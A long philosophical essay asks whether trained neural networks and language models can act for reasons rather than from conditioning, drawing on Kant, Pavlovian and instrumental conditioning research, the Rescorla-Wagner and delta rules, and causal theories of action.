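# Acting for reasons and conditioned responses: whether trained neural networks can represent the reasons for what they do

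## What it is to act for a reason, and what is asked about learning machines

To act for a reason is to do something in light of a consideration that favours doing it. People who act for reasons can usually name them, and others can object that the reasons are poor. A conditioned response is one that a stimulus comes to produce through its learned relation to another event, as when Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. People don't expect a dog to justify such a response. Artificial neural networks, the computing systems behind today's language models, also owe their behaviour to training, but they produce refusals, recommendations and moral verdicts, for which people ordinarily expect reasons. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system can act for a reason, partly because they treat several different questions as one.

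### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" has more than one sense. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) gives the example of someone who oversleeps and misses a lecture. Her oversleeping is a reason why she missed it, but not a reason for which she missed it, because she did not consider the matter and decide to stay away. If she keeps oversleeping and sees her doctor about it, the oversleeping becomes a consideration she acts on.

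Philosophers distinguish these roles with three terms, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). An explanatory reason is whatever explains why something happened, including causes that the agent never considered. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not anyone notices it. If the woman's oversleeping is a symptom of an illness, it counts in favour of seeing a doctor even if she never learns that she overslept. Esterhazy (2013), in *Reasons for Action*, quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that my being unaware of a reason does not show that there is none.

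Conversely, someone can act in the light of a consideration that does not count in favour of the act. Suppose her clock is two hours fast and she has been getting up on time all along. She still goes to the doctor in the light of her supposed oversleeping, but the oversleeping cannot count in favour of the visit, because it never happened. Her belief that she has been oversleeping explains the visit.

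Normative reasons can also compete. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason outweighs the other.

Explanatory reasons are easy to find for any machine. As Sandis notes, its programming and surroundings together explain what it does. He asks whether a robot can also act in light of considerations that it takes to favour acting that way.

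### Kant's shopkeeper

An agent can do exactly what a normative reason favours and still not do it for that reason. The standard illustration comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A merchant ought not to overcharge inexperienced customers. Where trade is brisk, a prudent merchant keeps one fixed price for everybody, so that a child buys as cheaply as anyone else. The customers get honest service, but Kant denies that this is enough to show that the merchant acted from duty or from principles of honesty, because his own advantage required the same prices. We need not suppose that he is fond of his customers either.

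The philosopher Velleman contrasts the first shopkeeper with a second, who would like to shortchange people and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Both give correct change, and on an ordinary day an observer could not tell them apart. Their behavior differs when honesty is no longer profitable, as with a tourist who will never return and cannot count the local coins. Kant calls conformity to the moral law "only contingent and precarious" when it rests on some other ground, because that ground will sometimes produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones.

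Kant also doubted that we can tell which shopkeeper we are dealing with. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026), he holds that experience can never establish with complete certainty that even one dutiful action rested on moral grounds alone. Any test that requires certainty about a machine's grounds therefore requires more than people can supply about themselves.

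### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has an adjustable number called its weight. The network turns its input into numbers, each layer combines and transforms what it receives from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. Training the network means changing its weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers train a conversational model in steps that amount to prediction, imitation and scoring.

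Prediction comes first and uses the most text, often trillions of words. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good network gives "be" a high probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. The resulting network can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

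For that, developers collect examples of requests paired with good responses and train the network further to imitate those responses, which makes similar ones more probable. Further training on a narrower set of examples or scores is called fine-tuning.

The model then writes several responses to a request, and people rank them for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Developers convert the rankings into numerical scores, commonly by training a second network to predict what people would prefer, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the answer can provide the score instead. Companies vary these methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also experimented with training on machine-written documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow.

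Training a network resembles conditioning in both prediction and scoring. In prediction, the network learns what tends to follow what, much as a dog learns that food follows a signal. In scoring, a good result strengthens whatever produced it, as when people train animals with treats. A further likeness is that the adjustment of the weights depends only on how a person ranks the responses. Someone with an excellent reason for ranking a response first and someone with a silly one would produce the same adjustment if their rankings were the same. Unlike Pavlov's dogs, however, the network learns to predict text full of people giving and disputing reasons.

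We cannot tell what a system learned just from how it was trained. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot reason. A network trained only on prediction may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems if those abilities help it predict. Millière and Buckner also warn against concluding too quickly that a model can reason, because it can be right for the wrong reasons, by relying on superficial patterns that happen to go with correct answers.

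### An assistant that keeps a confidence

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant built on a language model. An employee tells the assistant in confidence that she has multiple sclerosis and asks for help planning her hours. The next day her employer asks the assistant what is wrong with her, and it declines to say.

The refusal is justified by the fact that she gave the information in confidence. Her message also contained medical vocabulary, which is a cue: a feature that accompanies a normative reason in the training data but does not itself justify the response. If she had announced her diagnosis to the whole company and invited questions, the medical words would have been the same, but this reason to refuse would not have existed. Suppose that confided information and medical information almost always occurred together in the assistant's training examples. A network that had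 learned to refuse when information was confided would then have scored nearly the same as one that had learned to refuse at medical words.

One question is whether the assistant *tracks* the reason, meaning that its outputs vary with the presence of the normative reason, by whatever route. One can test this by changing the facts and observing the answers. For example, one employee confides that she is applying for a job elsewhere, which is not a medical matter. Another has made her diagnosis public and wants her employer to know the details. An assistant that tracks confidences withholds the job application and discusses the diagnosis. One that responds to medical words instead does the reverse, even though it would have answered correctly on any test drawn from cases like its training examples. Tracking is therefore always relative to a range of cases, and a claim that a system tracks a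 reason should state the range over which someone has checked it.

Even if the assistant's refusals track the reason very well, it may not be *responding* to the reason. To respond, it must refuse because of a representation of the fact that is the reason. Suppose the company routes all confidential conversations through one channel, and the network has learned to refuse whenever a record bears that channel's number. As long as the routing holds, its refusals vary perfectly with confidentiality, but the internal state that produces them represents a channel number rather than confidentiality. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to tell whether it responds to the reason. As Millière and Buckner explain, they may be able to read information off a network's internal activity that the network doesn't use, so they also have to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour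 changes.

Suppose that they do, and that a representation of "she told me this in confidence" drives the refusal. The assistant still might not take the confidence *as a reason*, that is, treat it as counting in favour of what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so and sees nothing to be said for it. He may register that the radio is off, and this may be what makes him reach for the switch, but he does not seem to be acting for a reason. Similarly, a representation of a confidence might simply trigger a refusal. If the assistant treated the confidence as counting in favour of silence, we would expect it to count against other actions too, such as dropping hints, and to give way when the employee releases the assistant from it or when somebody's life is at stake.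 Whether such a pattern would be all there is to taking something as a reason, or only a sign of it, depends on which theory of acting for a reason one accepts.

A yes to the last question does not guarantee a yes to the others. For example, a new secretary may take confidences very seriously but be very bad at recognizing when someone has told her something in confidence. *Against Coercion* (2026), which defends the idea that AI systems can be responsive to reasons, similarly allows that a weakly reasons-responsive agent need not do the best thing in every situation.

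Writers who appear to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions. *Against Coercion* says that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree, because no system could manage demanding exchanges with people without tracking what those people want and why. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide such models' outputs or that the models own those outputs as commitments. The premise about demanding exchanges concerns tracking reasons, while Keshet's objection about commitment is much closer to the question of whether a model takes something as a reason. A model could track its users' reasons very well and still be open to that objection.

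### What hangs on the answer

Reliability in new situations is the most practical concern. A company that wants its assistant to keep confidences strictly needs only tracking, provided the tracking extends to every case that will come up. Nobody can test every case, so evidence about how the assistant arrives at its refusals is also evidence about what it will do in untested cases. Haas and colleagues made an argument of this kind in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, the paper calls proof of competence likely "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Haas and colleagues call the obstacle the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence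 Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the problem as the possibility that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath.

Some developers already train models on the assumption that giving them reasons helps. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic intends for its models, that good judgment and a few well-understood rules tend to generalise better than unexplained constraints. For example, they worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even when this does the user no good, might generalise to being the sort of entity that puts protecting itself from blame first. This is the company's working understanding, and testing it requires experiments that hold the behaviour fixed while varying the reasons supplied.

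The further questions matter more because they bear on responsibility. How much credit people get for doing the right thing depends largely on why they did it, which is why Kant denies moral worth to the merchant who charges fair prices out of prudence. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that sceptics about artificial moral agency point to several things machines lack, including the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them. Keshet concludes that language models cannot bear moral responsibility. If so, when an assistant leaks a diagnosis, the blame must fall on people, such as those who built the assistant or chose to rely on it. *Asymmetric Communication* itself puts less weight on the system's capacities and more on whether human practice gives it a standing from which it can be held to account.

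Moral status may also depend on the same distinction. The political philosopher John Rawls counted as a person anyone with two moral powers, one of which includes a desire to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine without feelings could in principle have both powers and so be a person, though they do not believe that any current system has them. They take "acting from" a principle to mean holding to it robustly across circumstances, including those where breaking it would be advantageous. They point out that a machine, unlike a citizen, can be tested for this by running it through many such circumstances. On their reading, even an added component that intercepts forbidden actions might help make a machine robust enough. Someone who thinks that acting from a principle means taking it as a reason will want more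 than robustness. Many philosophers instead tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. For them, an assistant's moral status would still be an open question even if it kept every confidence for the right reason.

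## What conditioned animals learn

In arguments about machines and reasons, Pavlov's dog is usually an example of behaviour that has causes but no reasons. How far a trained network resembles the dog depends on what the dog has learned. Experiments since the 1960s indicate that conditioned animals learn which events predict which, and that much of what they do depends on whether they still want what they have learned to expect. The popular account of what they learn comes from a theory that specialists gave up decades ago.

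### From reflex to prediction

Pavlov discovered conditioning while studying digestion (*The Basic Findings In Classical Conditioning*, a university course text). Food in the mouth makes a dog salivate without any training. Pavlov repeatedly presented a neutral signal, such as the ticking of a metronome, shortly before the food, until the signal alone made the dogs salivate. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus and the metronome the conditioned stimulus, or CS. In this Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning, the food comes whatever the dog does, whereas in instrumental (or operant) conditioning the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour, as when a rat presses a lever and gets a pellet.

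For much of the twentieth century, textbooks described Pavlov's result as a transferred reflex, in which a signal paired with food often enough takes over the food's power to produce the response. In *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), Robert Rescorla quoted five such descriptions, the latest from 1987, and wrote that "almost everything" was wrong with them. These descriptions imply that pairing is enough to produce learning, and that what the animal learns is the old response.

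Rescorla had tested the role of pairing twenty years earlier, in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (1968). He played rats twelve two-minute tones in each of five daily sessions. One group also received twelve brief shocks per session at random times, so that a shock was equally likely with the tone on or off. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that fell outside the tones, so on average both groups received the same number of shocks during the tones. A third group received as many shocks in total as the second, but at random times. Rescorla then played the tone while the rats pressed a lever, which they had earlier learned to do for food. Frightened rats stop pressing. The second group stopped, and the tone had little effect on the other two.

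A larger experiment with eighty rats varied the probability of shock both during the tone and without it. Rats with a 0.4 chance of shock in every two-minute interval, tone or no tone, showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 0.1 chance during the tone and none at other times showed considerably more, although they received far fewer shocks while it played. Fear depended on how much the tone changed the probability of a shock, which psychologists call the contingency between tone and shock.

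Contingency can also be negative. In an experiment Rescorla published in 1966, dogs received shocks only when a tone was off, and the tone came to reduce their fear. In *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, Rescorla (1967) therefore objected to comparing conditioned animals with animals that never receive the two events together. Those animals can learn that the signal means safety, so they don't show what an untrained animal would do.

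A tone counts in favour of expecting a shock if it raises the chance of one, but not if it leaves the chance unchanged, however many shocks happen to coincide with it. Over the schedules Rescorla tried, the rats' fear therefore tracked a normative reason for expecting a shock, whereas a count of pairings would not have.

Leon Kamin found another case in which pairing produced little or no learning. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), he first taught rats over sixteen trials that a noise preceded a shock. He then gave them eight trials in which a light came on together with the noise before the same shock, and finally tested the light alone. His measure was the suppression ratio, which is the number of lever presses during the signal divided by the sum of that number and the presses in an equal period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the signal made no difference,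 and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether. Rats that had received only the eight trials with light and noise together scored 0.05, so they had learned to fear the light. The rats with earlier noise training scored 0.45, almost the same as rats that had never received light and shock together (0.44).

Psychologists call this result blocking. Kamin's companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, reports that blocking also occurs when the light and noise are exchanged, and that even 24 trials with the combination did not overcome it. Blocking was partial after only four trials of earlier noise training.

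The rats did notice the light, although Kamin had at first suspected otherwise. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 on the first trial that combined the light with the noise, as if the change had briefly disturbed their expectation. And when Kamin left out the shock on the combined trials, the rats quickly learned that the combination was safe. But they did not learn from the light when it gave them no new information. If the shock rose from 1 to 4 milliamps when the light was introduced, the rats learned to fear the light, with a ratio of 0.14. If the shock was 4 milliamps throughout, much of the block remained (0.36). Kamin proposed that an outcome produces learning only to the extent that it surprises the animal.

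### Learning from error

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned surprise into arithmetic. Every stimulus has an associative strength V, which is roughly how strongly the animal expects the outcome because of it. After each trial, the strength of every stimulus that was present changes by

ΔV = r × (λ − V_total)

Here r is a learning rate, λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support (zero if the outcome does not occur), and V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present. The term in brackets is the prediction error. The full version splits r into one factor for how noticeable the signal is and another for the outcome.

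Suppose a light is paired with food, the learning rate is 0.2, and the maximum associative strength is 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the light gains 0.2. On the second the error is 0.8, so it gains 0.16. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten trials the light's strength is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

In the next ten trials, a tone sounds together with the light, and food still follows. The error starts at only 0.11, and the light and tone each gain a fifth of it, about 0.02, on the first trial. Because both gain, the error shrinks by two-fifths per trial and soon nears zero, leaving the tone at about 0.05. If the light had received no earlier training, both would have started at zero with an error of 1, and the same ten pairings with food would have brought each to about 0.50.

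The same arithmetic applies to Kamin's stronger shock. If λ rises from 1 to 2 when the tone is introduced, the error is 1.11 instead of 0.11, and the tone's strength rises to about 0.55. If the food stops coming when the tone is introduced, λ is 0, the error is −0.89, and the tone's strength falls below zero, so it signals that food will not come. Rescorla's contingency results also follow if the chamber counts as another stimulus. Shocks without the tone increase the chamber's strength, and the chamber then blocks the tone.

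Some results do not fit the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Animals are slow to learn about a signal they have often met without consequence, although under the rule those exposures produce no error and so should change nothing. An animal that has stopped responding because the food stopped coming often starts again after a rest, although the signal's associative strength should be gone. Kamin also found that an unexpected second shock five seconds after each combined trial weakened blocking, even though the extra shock did not speed up ordinary conditioning, as a larger λ would have done. Pearce and Hall (1980) contrast theories of the Rescorla–Wagner kind, in which a predicted outcome loses its ability to produce learning, with theories in which the signal itself becomes less effective. Despite such difficulties, Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*,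 counted the model among the most influential in experimental psychology, with uses extending to the study of how people learn categories and judge correlations.

It is also, almost symbol for symbol, a rule for training neural networks. In the simplest networks, each input xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the output y is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a way of training such networks in 1960, now usually called the delta rule:

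Δwᵢ = r × (t − y) × xᵢ

In the delta rule, the target t is what the output should have been. The rule becomes the Rescorla–Wagner rule if x is 1 for a stimulus that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the weights are associative strengths, and t is λ. Rescorla called the two rules "virtually identical".

The delta rule is a case of the general method engineers use to train language models. If error is measured as half the squared difference between target and output, increasing a weight changes the error at the rate −(t − y) × xᵢ. Changing each weight by a small multiple of this rate, with the sign reversed, gives the delta rule. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of a textbook on the computational foundations of neuroscience, explains Pavlovian conditioning by this kind of gradual optimisation.

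The comparison between a conditioned animal and a trained network has a precise basis in how the strengths of associations change, but an equation for that change doesn't determine what they connect. A strong association might link the light directly to salivating, or to some representation of food.

### What the signal brings to mind

Animals often respond to a signal differently from how they respond to the outcome it signals, which we wouldn't expect if conditioning transferred a reflex. Rescorla points out that a shock makes a rat more active, whereas a tone that signals the shock makes it go still. If the signal is a prod in the cage, the rat tries to bury it. Pigeons peck at a lit disc that signals food, but when a tone signals the same food, they only become more active. They have still learned that the tone signals food, because they start to peck at a new signal that precedes the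 tone.

Signals can also change what an animal does for a reward. Rescorla and Ruth Colwill let rats pull a chain for pellets or press a lever for sugar water. A signal for pellets made them favour the chain, and a signal for sugar water made them favour the lever. The older view that conditioning transfers a reflex to a new stimulus does not explain why a signal should affect one of these actions more than the other.

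Rescorla concluded that in conditioning an animal learns relations among events and so comes to represent its world. He told his students to think of a scientist looking for the cause of something, because an animal tends to associate a signal with an outcome just when the scientist would suspect a cause. Like the scientist, the animal starts with expectations. John Garcia and Robert Koelling had shown in 1966 that rats readily connect a taste with later illness and a light or noise with pain, but connect them poorly the other way round. Rescorla meant the comparison as a memory aid, and it doesn't imply that rats reason about causes. The Rescorla–Wagner rule uses a subtraction to produce blocking, which looks like a sensible causal inference.

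Experimenters can test whether an animal's learning includes the outcome by changing how much the animal wants that outcome after training, then checking whether the signal still has its effect. For example, they can train an animal with food and then spoil the food. If the signal works through a representation of the food, the response should weaken at once. If the signal drives the response directly, the response should stay the same until the animal tastes the food again. The experimenter must not deliver any food during the test, because the animal could learn something new from it.

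In 1975, Peter Holland and Rescorla paired a signal with food until the signal made rats active. They then devalued the food, either by spinning the rats rapidly after they ate it, which made them ill, or by letting them eat until they were full. Both treatments reduced the rats' activity in response to the signal. The rats had also learned second-order signals, which had preceded the first signal but never the food. Responses to these hardly changed, much as the old reflex theory would predict. In Rescorla's later experiments on pigeons, however, pecking at a second-order signal did depend on the current value of whatever it had signalled. So even in Pavlovian conditioning, the response depends on the outcome's current value only in some cases.

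Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported a more dramatic case in 2013. Their rats learned that when one metal lever appeared, water about three times as salty as the sea would be squirted into their mouths. They found the water disgusting and backed away from the lever. Another lever preceded sugar, and they approached and nibbled that one. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt, a craving they had never had before. When the salt lever next appeared, before they had tasted salt in this new state, the rats approached and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever.

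The rats' experiences with that lever had all been unpleasant, so they would have stayed away from it if they had learned only a record of past rewards. They must have retained something more specific about what the lever predicted, and the value of that outcome could then change with their new bodily state.

Pavlovian responses are much less flexible when it comes to their own consequences. In work published in 1965, Fred Sheffield withheld food whenever a dog salivated at the signal, but the dog went on salivating. Its response reflected the fact that food was likely, but not the effect of salivating. To study behavior that depends on its consequences, researchers turned to instrumental learning.

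### Goal-directed action and habit

Chris Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard experiment in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food, such as sugar pellets, and received another kind whether or not they pressed. After the rats had eaten one of the two foods, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make them averse to it. Some rats were made averse to the food they had earned, and others to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

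The rats that had lost their taste for the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than those that had lost their taste for the free food. Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a food, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. The rats had apparently learned which food the lever produced, and their pressing depended on how much they now valued that food. This is goal-directed action, which depends on what the animal has learned about the action's outcome and on the outcome's present value.

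An animal's sensitivity to the value of an outcome does not always last. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after he devalued the food, while rats that had made 500 pressed as much as before. When the presses produced food again, the rats in the second group left it uneaten. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the response whatever the outcome is worth.

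Engineers have built both kinds of control into machines. A model-free learner stores how much reward each action has brought in each situation, while a model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out the consequences before acting. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in simulated agents that search for a hidden target, giving more weight to whichever had been predicting more reliably. A third component, modelled on Pavlovian learning, steered the agents away from hazardous areas. The combination learned faster than standard methods. All three components learn from experience, but only the model-based one could respond immediately to a devalued outcome.

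Researchers have found it hard to show that enough repetition turns people's actions into habits. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported in 2009 that volunteers who had practised for three days kept pressing a button for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas volunteers with one day's practice cut back. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments, one modelled on that study, in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues did get people to make well-practised responses, by forcing them to respond before they had time to prepare the correct one. This suggests that practice can build a habit that people usually override.

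The amount of training is therefore weak evidence about the kind of control it has produced. This matters for language models, which train on far more examples than any rat.

### Beliefs, desires and propositions

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson used these findings to propose a test for when an animal's behaviour is intentional, meaning that a belief and a desire explain it. The behaviour must depend on the causal relation between the action and its outcome, which is evidence that the animal believes the action produces the outcome. It must also depend on the outcome's current value, which is evidence of a desire.

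Behaviour that looks purposeful can fail the belief test. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where a food bowl moved away from them at twice their speed when they ran towards it, and came towards them when they ran away. The chicks could eat only by retreating, but they kept chasing the bowl. They ran towards the food even though this moved it further away, which suggests that they weren't running because they believed it would get them to the food. Lever pressing by rats passes the belief test, because rats press less if the experimenter starts to deliver just as much food without a press. The devaluation experiments suggest that it also passes the test for desire.

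In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill gives a simplified example of an odd feature of this desire. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then make it ill after it drinks some, so that it will avoid the sugar the next time it encounters it. If the rat is given the lever before then, it presses as hard as ever. When sugar arrives, it turns away, and then it stops pressing. Butterfill's explanation is that the rat kept wanting the sugar until it discovered that it no longer liked it. Adams and Dickinson's rats did press less with no food on offer, but they had fallen ill after eating the food several times, so they had already encountered it after coming to dislike it.

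Butterfill concludes that an association could not be controlling the rat. The initial pressing is weak evidence for this, since a habit would also have kept the rat at the lever. Balleine and Dickinson published better evidence in 1991. After the illness, they let some rats taste the sugar again with no lever present. When the lever returned and delivered nothing, these rats pressed less than rats that had not tasted the sugar again. They had no chance to learn that pressing led to something nasty, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had just learned about the sugar.

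This is good evidence that a representation of the outcome helps cause a rat to press the lever, but it does not show that the rat regards the sugar as a reason to press it. Butterfill thinks rats probably cannot consider reasons as reasons, and classes their pressing as purposive but unreflective. Whether an animal could act for a reason without considering it as a reason depends on one's account of acting for a reason.

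For humans, the dispute is over whether associative learning involves anything simpler than reasoning. Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued in 2009 that people learn associations by forming and evaluating propositions, such as "the light causes the shock". Unlike a simple link between light and shock, a proposition can be true or false, and it specifies how the two are related. They saw no need for a separate mechanism that forms links automatically.

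Blocking is one of their main examples. Suppose a patient gets a rash from eggs, and an equally severe rash from eggs and nuts together. One can infer that nuts do nothing only by assuming that two causes would produce a worse rash than one, and that the rash was not already as bad as it could be. In such experiments, people show more blocking when their instructions or earlier training support those assumptions. They show less when a second task occupies their attention, as one would expect if blocking takes effort.

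Pierre Perruchet's experiments are hard to explain on the propositional view. People heard a tone that was followed half the time by a puff of air to the eye. After several puffs in a row, they thought another puff was less likely (the gambler's fallacy), yet they blinked more at the tone. If a single set of beliefs governed both the expectation and the blinking, they should have blinked less. Critics take this as a sign that people have an automatic process of association as well as the capacity to reason. Defenders have replied that recent puffs may make the eye more reactive, without any learning about the tone.

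Rats show blocking, and both sides accept that people do too. The same pattern of responses can come from an inference about causes or from repeated error correction, so researchers need further evidence, such as the effect of instructions, to tell which process produced it.

### Associationism after deep learning

Associationism is the family of theories according to which minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. By the end of the twentieth century, many cognitive scientists thought it too weak to explain human thought. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why associative networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild argues in *The New Associationism* (2026) that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has largely overcome that objection.

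His argument depends on how much engineers have achieved with supervised learning, in which a system produces an output, compares it with a target, and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. They have extended this method beyond sorting labelled pictures by finding less obvious targets. For a language model, the target is the actual next token. To train an image generator, they add random noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise. Chess offers little feedback beyond a win or a loss at the end, so they train a network to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as the targets.

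Rothschild thinks this vindicates the associationist ideas that the same learning process can serve very different tasks and that learning proceeds by small corrections of error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. His conclusion about human learning depends on whether these systems are useful models of people, a question he leaves to psychology and neuroscience. Brain research offers some support, since dopamine signals closely parallel the errors used to train game-playing programs. Rescorla, however, stressed that conditioning is often fast, with good learning after five or six trials. A simple model could learn that quickly with a high learning rate, but language models need vastly more examples than any person hears.

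The delta rule alone would not have produced any of these systems, because it can train only connections that lead directly to an output with a known target. Suppose that food follows a red light and food follows a striped light, but no food follows the two together. With a single layer of weights, red and striped each need a strength near 1. Together they add up to 2, so the system predicts food most strongly when none comes. No choice of two weights solves the problem. Yet Rescorla's pigeons learned a discrimination of this form without difficulty. Adding a further stimulus that stands for "red and striped together" lets the Rescorla–Wagner rule solve the problem, but then the theorist has supplied the feature that the animal had to find.

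A network with a layer between input and output can form the feature for itself. If a unit in the middle layer becomes active only when both lights are on, and has a weight of −2 to the output, the sum for the combination is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The difficulty lies in training that unit, since the data contain a target for the output (food or no food) but none for anything in between. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training deep networks, works out an error for the middle units from the errors at the output:

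errorₕ = sₕ × Σₖ (wₕₖ × errorₖ)

To find the error of a middle unit h, one multiplies the error at each output k by the weight that connects h to k, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by sₕ, the unit's current sensitivity to its own input. Each weight leading into the unit then changes by the learning rate times this error times the input, as in the delta rule. With many layers, the calculation repeats backwards, layer by layer.

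Backpropagation, like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, works by correcting errors. The Rescorla–Wagner rule only adjusts how strongly each of a fixed list of stimuli predicts the outcome, whereas backpropagation also changes which features of the input a deep network represents. In networks that process images, these features tend to run from edges and textures in the early layers to parts of objects in later ones. An office assistant that keeps confidences would also need a learned feature, since no single word in a conversation means "she told me this in confidence and has not released me from it".

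Rothschild grants that association does not explain everything about these systems, since much also depends on the architecture that engineers choose. Vision networks are built to treat every small patch of an image the same way, and language models use a mechanism called attention to control how information passes between the words of a text. Earlier associationists had nothing comparable. Rothschild also separates associationism from empiricism, the view that the mind's contents come from experience, because an associative learner could start with a good deal of innate structure.

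That separation weakens an earlier criticism. *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (Childers, Hvorecký and Majer, 2021) argued that deep learning gives empiricism little support, for reasons that resemble Noam Chomsky's objections to behaviourist theories of language in the 1950s. Behaviourists wanted to explain what people say by the probability of an utterance in given circumstances. Chomsky answered that this probability is effectively zero for almost any sentence, and that we often cannot tell which feature of the circumstances someone is responding to until we hear what they say. The paper concluded that machines would need hybrid designs, with some broadly Kantian structure, to match human cognition. Rothschild can accept that structure matters, but language models have since learned from the probabilities of words to converse and to solve Olympiad problems in mathematics, so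 it is hard to maintain that statistical learning from text could never get that far.

Rothschild draws the distinction most relevant to reasons, between the slow adjustment of weights in training and the fast processing of a new input afterwards. He holds that training is largely associationist, but that "what associationist training produces" need not be. A trained model's weights stay fixed while it works through a problem in several steps, and nothing resembling conditioning need be happening. Rescorla had made a related point about animals, distinguishing what they learn from how they show it in behaviour. Dismissing a language model as a conditioned system because of its training would therefore be a form of the redescription fallacy.

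## Accounts of acting for a reason

When rats press a lever less because they have come to dislike the food it delivers, what they have learned about the food guides their behaviour. Whether they are acting for a reason depends on which account of acting for a reason is correct, and philosophers have defended three main ones. On the causal account, a belief and a desire must cause the action in the right way. On the competence account, the action must manifest an ability to do what reasons favour. On the taking account, agents must treat the consideration they act on as counting in favour of the action.

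### The causal account

People usually have more reasons for an action than they act on. In *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, Blake-Turner (2022) gives the example of an umbrella that would keep off the rain, serve as a walking stick and complement his outfit. If he takes it only because it complements his outfit, the rain is not his reason, even though he knows it is raining. Something must connect the outfit, but not the rain, to his action, and the obvious candidate is causation.

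Until 1963, most philosophers denied that reasons were causes. Many thought that a reason explains an action by showing its point. Once we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, for example, we see the movement as signalling. Donald Davidson replied that this doesn't yet explain why the driver raised his arm, since he could have one reason to raise it but act for another. He might be approaching a turn and know that he ought to signal, but raise his arm only to wave to a friend.

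According to Davidson, someone acts for a reason when a pair of mental states causes the action. One is a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson called the pair the reason. Other causal theorists prefer to say that the reason is what the agent believes, for instance that the umbrella goes with the outfit, and that believing it causes the action.

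Critics objected that causes require laws, and that no strict law predicts what people with a given reason will do. Davidson answered that we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. He also accepted that people can be wrong about their own reasons. For example, a man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. If he acted only because he wanted Charles out of the way, that was his reason, even if he sincerely says he acted out of mercy.

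Davidson himself published the hardest case for the causal account in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His belief and desire caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. As the philosopher Bill Brewer points out, it would be misleading to say that the climber dropped his partner because he was fed up with holding him.

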